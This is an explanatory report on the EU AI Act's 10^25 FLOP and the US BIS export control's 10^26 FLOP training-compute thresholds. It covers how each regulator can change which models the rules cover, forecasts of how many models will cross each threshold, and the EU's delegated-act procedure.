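# How the EU AI Office and the US Bureau of Industry and Security can change which AI models their compute-based rules cover

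## The two rules, their thresholds and who runs them

The European Union and the United States have each written a rule that identifies the most powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European rule is part of the AI Act of 2024 and imposes safety duties on the companies that provide such models. The American rule is an export control, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian technology and on "dual-use" technology, which has both military and civilian uses. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European rule and 10^26 in the American one. Developers train larger models every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them, and each regulator will eventually have to decide whether to change it. The law gives the two regulators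 quite different ways to do so.

### What the rules count

Training starts with a mathematical structure full of numbers that produce meaningless output. The developer feeds in data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The final numbers are the model weights. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes them as values learned in training that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed-weight if the developer keeps them to itself.

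Training compute is the total number of operations that computers carry out in this process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Running at full speed, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach the European threshold, and ten thousand would take about a year to reach the American one.

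A developer can also calculate training compute from the model's design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the American control, contains a worked example for a very simple model with N weights. To pass one piece of data forward through the model, the computer performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes another 4N. One piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND. Researchers use the same formula as a rule of thumb for large language models, where the pieces of data are word fragments called tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold.

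The AI Act, BIS and the researchers Heim and Koessler differ on which operations belong in the total. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training (the long first run on bulk data), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning, the later and usually shorter training that adapts a model. BIS also counts pre-training and everything after it, but excludes collecting and curating data. It counts the generation of synthetic data only where unpublished data from a single model accounts for more than a tenth of the training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. If a rule counts fine-tuning, developers may also have to measure again for every adapted version. Heim and Koessler concede that fine-tuning and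 similar techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They want regulators to allow for that when they set the threshold and when they test the finished model.

### Why regulators count operations

A regulator who wants to oversee dangerous models would rather measure danger, or at least ability, but ability can be tested only once a model exists. Developers can estimate training compute earlier, from the model's planned structure and the planned amount of data, and most do so anyway before they commit tens of thousands of chips to a run. A regulator can therefore impose duties that start before training does. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who knows a run will cross the threshold can put strong cybersecurity in place from the first day, when there is already something to steal.

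Outsiders can also check the figure, since a company that rents out computing power knows how much a customer has used and can confirm the amount without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. The figure is also hard to game, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, while a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a test without making the model much worse.

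Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they call rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and all computing other than the final large run. Still, a threshold of this size spares most start-ups and university groups because they could not pay for such a run, at least until computing becomes much cheaper.

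The main weakness of the thresholds is the loose link between compute and risk. BIS chose compute as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance because researchers broadly agree that more compute improves a model of a given architecture, and it promised to consider better measures as they appear. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, are more open about how indirect the measure is. Compute predicts a model's error on its training task fairly well, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Each of these links is loose, and the last is probably the loosest, since the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope. Better training methods weaken the link between compute and risk further, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The researcher Sara Hooker argued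 in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete for such reasons.

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it would trigger notification, testing and perhaps some precautions that the developer could later drop, and tests of what the model can do would then determine the lasting safeguards. They add that the stricter the requirements, the higher the threshold should be. This principle is useful for comparing the two rules, which attach very different consequences to crossing their thresholds.

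### The European rule

Most of the AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk, not according to compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists risk levels ranging from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, to uses with little or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The definition covers these models however the provider puts them on the market, but excludes models still used only for research, development or prototyping.

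Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, chiefly to document the model and respect copyright law. These duties apply whatever the model's training compute, which makes sense because a small model can infringe copyright or privacy just as a large one can.

A second set of duties applies only to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, has a significant effect on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The market effect can result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if suitable technical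 tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is a proxy for capabilities that somebody could in principle assess directly. The Commission can therefore change which models the rule covers by changing the threshold or by deciding whether a particular model has high-impact capabilities.

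A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission. Article 55 also requires it to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. Heim and Koessler consider this largely consistent with their idea of a filter, since much of the required work is finding out how dangerous the model is. But the duties are costly, and they apply before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

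### The American rule

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology under its export controls. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025 BIS added ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A company then needed a licence, or had to qualify for an exception, to send such weights anywhere in the world. BIS would by default refuse licences for destinations outside a list of 18 allies and partners.

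BIS chose to control model weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Basic designs and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, while producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that many developers build in to stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Because weights are files, a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once, and BIS doubted that anyone could stop the spread after even one leak.

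BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because the weights of models below that level were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered their own models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, at about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. A presumption of refusal is a severe consequence to base on a crude measure, but the higher threshold at least fits Heim and Koessler's principle that strict requirements call for a high threshold.

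The EU duties apply to a model's provider, whereas the US control applied to the export of its weights. Suppose a company in California trains a closed-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps the weights on servers in the US and sells online access to customers in Paris and São Paulo. The US control would not have applied, because BIS placed no new restriction on using a model through an online service, but the company would owe the full set of systemic-risk duties in the EU. If it then wanted to store a copy of the weights in Brazil to serve customers there faster, the BIS control would have applied to the transfer and the AI Act would not. Publishing the weights would have removed the model from ECCN 4E091, but a provider that releases a systemic-risk model for anyone to download in Europe still has duties under the AI Act.

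Changing the threshold therefore has different effects under the two rules. If the Commission raised its threshold, some companies would have fewer safety duties for models they continued to sell. A higher US threshold would have let companies export some model weights without a licence, and BIS could not have retrieved them if that turned out to be a mistake.

### Who holds the powers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that providers of large models deal with in daily practice. It has no separate power to change the rules. Article 51 gives the Commission the formal powers to decide that a particular model belongs in the systemic-risk class and to amend the thresholds by delegated act. A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission amends non-essential parts of an EU law. The European Parliament or the Council, where the member states'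 governments sit, can object to it. The AI Office can do the technical work and draft the text, but the act has no legal force until the Commission adopts it.

BIS is also part of a larger body, the Department of Commerce. It acts for the Secretary of Commerce under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute it relied on for the January 2025 rule, and the department's Assistant Secretary for Export Administration signed that rule. But BIS set its own threshold by regulation, whereas the European threshold is in an act of the Parliament and Council that the Commission may amend only on the terms they set.

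In late 2026 only the European rule has any force. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, wherever the company has its headquarters. BIS began to rescind its framework on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But the rule's text had not been fully removed by 12 August 2026, when ECCN 4E091 still appeared in *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's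 continuously updated online edition of the regulations.

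## What happens to a fixed threshold over time

As training runs grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year, so a regulator ends up supervising models that are far behind the leading ones. At the same time, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so models with abilities that once worried legislators can stay below the threshold.

Counts of models above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, show how quickly a fixed threshold can come to cover more models. Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models and their training compute. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) records two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. Another 94 had probably crossed the threshold but lacked a confirmed compute figure. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the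 total at 324 or more by May 2025. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP set in 2017 to single out the largest models would therefore have covered hundreds of models eight years later.

### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, asked how quickly the same thing will happen to the European and American thresholds. They used Epoch's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023 to estimate roughly how developers divide a year's training compute between the largest run and smaller models of various sizes. They then projected the total stock of compute for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their forecast, and set aside a share of it for training, since companies also need compute to run finished models for users. They assigned part of this training compute to the largest run and divided the rest among smaller models according to how much less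 compute each uses than the largest run. The amount assigned to each size determines how many models of that size developers can train. Because the exact shares are unknown, they ran 1,000 simulations with varying values and reported the median and spread of the results.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes four that came out in 2023: Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25, GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2 × 10^25, GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25. Together they used about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. If that total grew 4.1 times in a year and developers divided it in the same proportions, the successors of these four models would use between 4 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest would pass the American threshold as well. Any model that used more than about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would also have a successor above the European threshold.

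The list has 17 models from 2024. The 14 with numerical estimates together used about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the total did at least triple. But the largest two, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, used only about 3.8 × 10^25 each, an eighth of the total, and none of the 14 came near 10^26. Developers had spread their compute over many models of similar size. The largest run's share of total compute therefore strongly affects how many models are above each threshold, and on these figures it fell from a half to an eighth in a single year.

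The table below shows Kumar and Manning's median results. The counts are cumulative, so the columns of new models show each year's count minus the previous year's.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | New that year | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | – | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 23 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 34 |

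The projections for the end of 2028 are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

The growth is superlinear, meaning that more models cross the threshold each year than the year before, but it is slower than exponential. The count above 10^25 nearly doubles in 2025 and then grows by 71%, 52% and 41%. If the largest run grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, it moves away from a fixed threshold by 0.6 of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) every year. If about 15 models also come out each year within every order of magnitude below the largest run, then about nine more models cross the threshold each year than the year before. The yearly additions in the table do rise by eight to ten at a time. When yearly additions grow by a constant amount, the total grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than exponential.

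In this forecast, if a regulator multiplies the threshold by ten, the number of models it covers returns to its old level after about two years. The table shows this because the American threshold is ten times the European one. The American figures for 2026, 2027 and 2028 are 24, 47 and 81, close to the European figures of 23, 45 and 77 for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

A threshold can also be frontier-relative, meaning that it is set as a distance from the largest training run to date and moves as that run grows. Kumar and Manning call this "frontier-connected". If the threshold covers all models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number hardly grows because the distance between the threshold and the largest run stays the same, whereas it widens under a fixed threshold.

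That number is less certain than its narrow range suggests. A month later, Epoch AI made a rival forecast that also depended on the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch projects 11 such models in 2030 in its median scenario, three in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. The conservative figure is the historical median since 2010. Epoch counts only notable models, so the two forecasts cover slightly different populations, but a regulator who planned for 15 models a year could plausibly get a handful or several dozen.

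The largest run also grows in jumps. By Epoch's estimates, no model exceeded Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for more than a year. Then Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, reached 4.6 × 10^26. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would have jumped from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 18 models on the list that came out before 2025 and have a numerical estimate, only Gemini Ultra exceeds the new threshold. A regulator who applied it to existing models would have stopped covering the other 17 because of one company's decision. Averaging over several large runs, or following the trend instead of the latest record, would make the threshold change more gradually.

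### How far to trust the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their method against the years 2020 to 2023. Even a close match would prove little, because they took their shares from data that includes those years. The years after 2023 are a better test, though Kumar and Manning were writing in April 2025 and knew much of what had happened in 2024.

They also acknowledge several limits. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it advances the state of the art, attracts many citations or users, costs a lot to train or has historical importance. Its list of notable models leaves out ordinary ones, and as a threshold falls further behind the leading models, more of the models above it will be ordinary. Of the 324 or more models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, Epoch AI considered only 156 notable. The criteria have also changed. Kumar and Manning list a minimum of 1,000 citations, while the *Inclusion* section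 of Epoch AI's documentation now requires more than 5,000. A forecast based on these records is therefore likely to undercount the models above a threshold that stays fixed for many years.

The data are also limited. Seven years give only seven observations of the largest run's share, so one unusual year, such as 2023 or 2024, can shift the average.

A third limit makes the forecast overstate, rather than understate, how many models the rules cover. Some of the models in the forecast will never reach the European or American market, and a provider has no duties under the AI Act for a model that nobody offers in the Union. The figure for 10^26 would overstate the reach of the American control even more, since that control left out open-weight models and applied only when somebody exported the weights.

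The assumption that compute grows 4.1 times a year now looks somewhat high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If quarterly sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at about the same rate. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the largest run moves 0.4 of an order of magnitude further from the threshold each year, and the rough calculation above still gives about 147 models above 10^25 at the end of 2028, compared with 165. The forecast depends more on how many developers can train close to the frontier than on exactly how fast the frontier advances.

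Epoch AI's forecast is close to Kumar and Manning's in the short run, but the two diverge after the start of 2027. Epoch also began by estimating the largest training run, based on investment, hardware prices and training length, and then drew models at random from the historical distribution of sizes between 2010 and 2024. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with ten in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. By 2030, Epoch's median reaches 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The median nearly doubles every year, while growth in Kumar and Manning's forecast is already slowing. Epoch concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold.

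### How many models have crossed

Epoch's list already had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. This contradicts a later report by Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor with a blog on AI compliance, that the number rose from 12 to 30 between 20 April and 2 May 2026. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, so somebody may have mistaken the number of companies for the number of models.

Few of the 33 figures come from the developers. Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and the most downloaded open models, and estimated the training compute of each candidate. Where a company had published the number of weights and the amount of data, or the number of chips and the length of training, Epoch calculated the compute from those figures. Where it had published neither, Epoch estimated the compute from test scores. For each test, its researchers fitted a curve relating compute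 to score for models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched the unknown model's score. To check the method, they left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

Epoch labels nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the whole database, uses a slightly different scale and gives a 90% interval for each grade. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of three of the true value, a "likely" figure within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. If a model has a "likely" estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could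 be far below the European threshold or just above the American one.

Epoch believed that 22 models beyond the 33 were below 10^25 but could not rule them out. The true number in mid-2025 may therefore have been between the low twenties, if the speculative entries among the 33 are wrong, and 55. Three of the speculative entries (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) are video generators, which may not perform a wide enough range of tasks to be general-purpose models. Two others, OpenAI's o1 and o3, probably build on an earlier large model, although Epoch tries to count a model and its later variants only once.

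With these reservations, the forecast for 10^25 has held up well so far. Judging by release dates, 21 of the 33 models came out before the end of 2024, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 23. Another 12 followed in roughly the first half of 2025, compared with a forecast of 22 for the whole year. Extrapolating from that pace gives a total of between 70 and 80 at the end of 2026, which is about the same as the forecast. The latest public indication is vaguer. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

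The number of known models above 10^26 FLOP is much harder to reconcile with either forecast. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed only Grok-3 and, as a speculative entry, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic probably trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In a later summary, which is undated but links to survey data from July 2026, Epoch added Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and called it the largest known training run. That makes three known models, one of which may be below 10^26, compared with the two dozen or more that both forecasts projected by the end of 2026.

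The same summary estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth had continued at that rate after Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Either the largest runs have stopped growing so fast, or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate them. Public data cannot settle which explanation is right, though secrecy surely accounts for some of the gap, since the list has no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. An outside body could hardly administer a frontier-relative threshold on this evidence. A regulator is in a better position if companies must report their training compute to it, provided that the company with the largest run is one of them.

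### The same ability for less compute

The second trend is algorithmic efficiency, the gain from better model designs, data and training methods. It is usually expressed as a yearly factor. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take a third of that in 2024 and a twenty-seventh, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, in 2026. If it improves sixfold a year, an equally capable model would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 2026. On the cost estimates that Heim and Koessler used, the price of the training run would fall from $7 million to about $260,000 at the threefold rate and $32,000 at the sixfold rate, even if computing got no cheaper.

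Both rates are illustrations, and the difference between them is large. After three years the two answers are a factor of eight apart, and after five years a factor of 32. It is also hard to narrow the range. To measure efficiency properly, researchers would have to train many large models that differ in one respect only. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, call such experiments prohibitively expensive and suggest that the enforcement authorities might fund some themselves. (Heim is the same researcher who wrote with Koessler, and the study was prepared for the Commission's science service without representing the Commission's position.)

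There may be no single rate of progress, since it differs from task to task. In an extreme example, Epoch AI found that the cost of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies also contributed to that fall, so it doesn't measure training efficiency, but the wide range is still a reason to distrust any single number.

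Greater efficiency has not led companies to spend less. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has so far used these gains to build larger and better models. Each new model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute is therefore more capable than the last but further behind the frontier. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, the ratio of frontier compute to 10^25 FLOP grows 125-fold between 2023 and 2026. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is still much better than one from 2023, because matching it with 2023 methods would take 27 times as much compute.

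A model that first crosses 10^25 in 2026 may be far behind the leading models and still more capable than any that existed when legislators chose the number. This complicates a common argument for raising the European threshold, that it now covers outdated models. The argument does hold for some models, such as GPT-4 and Inflection-2, which are still on the list of 33.

### Other ways to get ability without training compute

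Efficiency gains of this kind are at least gradual. Three other developments weaken the link between training compute and ability more abruptly.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns from worked answers instead of the raw text the large model learned from, and it can gain a good part of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a standard test of mathematical reasoning, on which earlier models had needed around 34 billion weights to score 80%. Researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion weights from 45% to 68% by training it further on high-quality synthetic data, which took about 2% more compute. A model with 125 million weights reached 63% in a similar way.

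These results come from one narrow test, and small models still seem less flexible than large ones across different fields. But the results show that a developer can improve a particular skill with very little compute. That matters to a regulator worried about one specific skill, such as help with a cyberattack, even if the model is mediocre at everything else.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Developers of language models now use it after the long first run on text to improve reasoning. Before that, fine-tuning usually added very little to the total compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that all training after the first run added about 20%, and the gain in reasoning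 was out of proportion to the added compute. They note that they have only this one case, because other leading companies publish nothing comparable, and that they would not have predicted it a year earlier. No DeepSeek model is among the 33 on Epoch's list.

Reinforcement learning can also shift computation towards producing training examples. In 2017 DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that searching for each move, which produced the examples, took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took 10^11, about 540 times less. If the training of language models develops in the same way, the total will depend heavily on whether a rule counts the production of examples, which is a matter for the Commission's guidelines.

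The third development is the use of more computation during inference, the running of a finished model. A model often answers better if it can perform more operations on a question, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first widely known model to rely on this. Operations used to answer users' questions don't count towards training compute. A smaller model that reasons for several minutes could therefore match the answers of a large model that responds at once, but only the large model might cross the threshold. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

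Outsiders also can't reliably estimate a reasoning model's training compute from its test results, because the extra computation at inference raises the scores. Epoch AI declined to apply this method to o1 for that reason. As companies rely more on inference, training compute and performance each become less useful for estimating the other.

A model still seems to need a substantial first training run before the other techniques improve it much, and the companies with the most compute can use the same techniques on larger models. Distillation also requires that somebody has already trained the large model. These developments therefore make it easier for an unknown company to follow close behind the leaders, but do little to help it overtake them. Epoch AI found in October 2026, for example, that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months.

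### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk to loosen gradually. They regarded efficiency gains as steady technical progress, not as a way to evade the rules. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between the compute used in the first training run and a model's ability had already weakened. Both groups still recommend compute thresholds because they think nothing better is available early enough.

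The alternatives are better measures of what regulators care about, but they are harder to obtain. Heim and Koessler discuss direct estimates of risk, tests of a model's capabilities, and "effective compute", which is training compute corrected for efficiency. In the example above, a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026 would have an effective compute of 10^25 by the standards of 2023. This would solve the problem of efficiency, but nobody knows whether to multiply by three or by six for each year. The number of users is a good guide to how many people a failure would affect, but nobody knows it before release. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep compute as the first filter and add other measures as compute becomes less reliable, in particular capability tests to find the most able models and user numbers to find the most widely used ones.

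It is acceptable for a first filter to pick up some harmless models, but they take up the regulator's and the company's time, and more of it as the number of covered models rises from 23 to 165. Heim and Koessler also point out that the newly covered companies will tend to be smaller and poorer, so the same duties will burden them more. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since a model below the threshold may get no scrutiny unless the regulator has another way to reach it.

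The threshold may also influence the compute use it measures. Erben and colleagues warn that companies may favour methods that keep them below the threshold and avoid promising ones that use a lot of compute. Their example is model merging, which combines two separately trained models. If the rule adds up the compute of both, the total doubles, but the merged model's ability improves much less.

It is unclear whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, smaller runs produce the same ability, which is a reason to lower it. But Heim and Koessler list several reasons to raise it: experience may show that models of a certain size do little harm, the burden on small companies grows, and society may learn to cope. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is less alarming once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws.

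Whether a regulator should lower or raise the threshold over time depends on which models it wants to cover. To cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold each year, it would soon be supervising models that a university department could afford. The threshold has to rise if the aim is instead to cover the most advanced models of the day. The AI Act leans towards this second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under that definition, a model only as good as GPT-4 no longer has high-impact capabilities in 2026, regardless of how much compute it took.

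The American control was closer to the first aim. BIS set its threshold with particular dangerous activities in mind, and those activities stay dangerous when better models appear. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 can be matched with about 10^25 two years later. A company could export the weights of the newer model without a licence, even if BIS had fully enforced its rule.

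## How the Commission can change the EU threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in Article 51 and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators that help to identify systemic-risk models. It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The legislators gave algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. They set no deadline and no upper or lower limit for a new threshold.

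The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that it can change some parts without the full legislative procedure, including the threshold and the list of high-risk uses of AI. The Commission must review that list every year, but Article 51 sets no schedule for reviewing the threshold.

### What changes the wording allows

The power to "amend" the threshold lets the Commission raise or lower it. Of the legislators' two examples, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it leads to larger training runs, while algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, if the aim is to keep covering equally capable models.

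Whether that is the aim depends on what "state of the art" means. Like the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, the European Commission's explanation of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models. It describes the risk of large-scale harm from these models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact, and uses "state-of-the-art" as a synonym for "most advanced". On this reading, the threshold should keep pace with the most advanced models, and the Commission could easily justify raising it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. If ability came from training compute alone, a developer who had just reached the threshold would need methods about 50 times as efficient as xAI's to match Grok 4.

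If the Commission raised the threshold, some models below it could still be covered, because Article 51(1)(a) places any model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class, whatever its training compute. Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, and a company then released a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations that matched the leading models on most tests. The company would still have to meet the systemic-risk duties in principle, but the Commission would have to show that the model has high-impact capabilities instead of relying on its training compute.

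To lower the threshold, the Commission would need evidence that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match the most advanced ones. This is plausible, since OpenAI's small reasoning models probably took less than that to train and compensate by using more computation at inference. But a lower threshold would also cover many models that are far less capable. The Commission would struggle to show that such a change is necessary, because it can already designate an unusually strong model individually.

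A threshold set relative to the most advanced models would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than any fixed number. The Commission could rewrite Article 51(2) so that the presumption applied above, for example, one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest model on the EU market. Article 51(3) does not expressly require the threshold to be a fixed number. However, providers would need to know how much compute a competitor had used to work out their own duties, and companies rarely publish that. EU law requires rules that impose burdens to be clear enough for people to know their obligations, so the Commission would probably have to publish the current figure.

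A formula would also weaken Parliament's and the Council's control over the Commission. They could object to the formula when the Commission adopted it, but not to later changes in the number it produced. The more discretion the Commission kept, for instance over which training runs to count, the more its updates would look like amendments made without the required procedure. It would be safer to adopt a new number by delegated act every year or so, using a method the Commission had published in advance. Providers would always have a definite number to plan with, though it would already be somewhat out of date when it took effect.

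The Commission has less freedom over benchmarks and indicators, which it may only "supplement". In *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14) in 2016, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a power to amend lets the Commission change or delete parts of a law, while a power to supplement only lets it fill in detail, in a separate act that respects the whole of the law. The Court annulled a Commission regulation on transport funding because it added new text to the annex of a law that the Commission could only supplement.

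Article 51 mentions benchmarks and indicators without naming any, so the Commission has plenty of detail to fill in. It could decide that a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores above a certain level on named tests, whatever its compute, which would cover a very capable model that took little compute to train. It is harder to see how the Commission could limit the presumption to models that used more than 10^25 FLOP and also did well on the tests. Such a rule would narrow the presumption without changing the compute threshold.

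The Commission might defend a combined test by citing Article 51(3), which refers to the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" even though paragraph 1 contains no number. If the threshold in paragraph 1 is the required level of capability, the Commission has more room to redefine what a model must be able to do. A court might well decide that one loosely drafted phrase is too little support for this reading.

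The number of users would be a poor indicator of capability because it measures a model's reach. The Act deals with reach in Annex XIII, which sets the criteria for decisions on single models and which the Commission can amend under a separate power. Article 51(3) does not let the Commission change the duties in Article 55 or the definition of high-impact capabilities. Only Parliament and the Council can change those, by passing a new law.

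### The procedure and how long it takes

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament and the Council delegate to the Commission the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. That law must define the power's aims, content, scope and duration. The European Commission's *Article 97* page lists the conditions for the AI Act.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as these experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The national experts advise but do not vote, so they cannot block a draft. The Commission normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.

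The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at once. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend the act. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force before the period ends. Unlike some EU laws, Article 97 has no clause that lets an urgent delegated act apply immediately, with objections possible afterwards.

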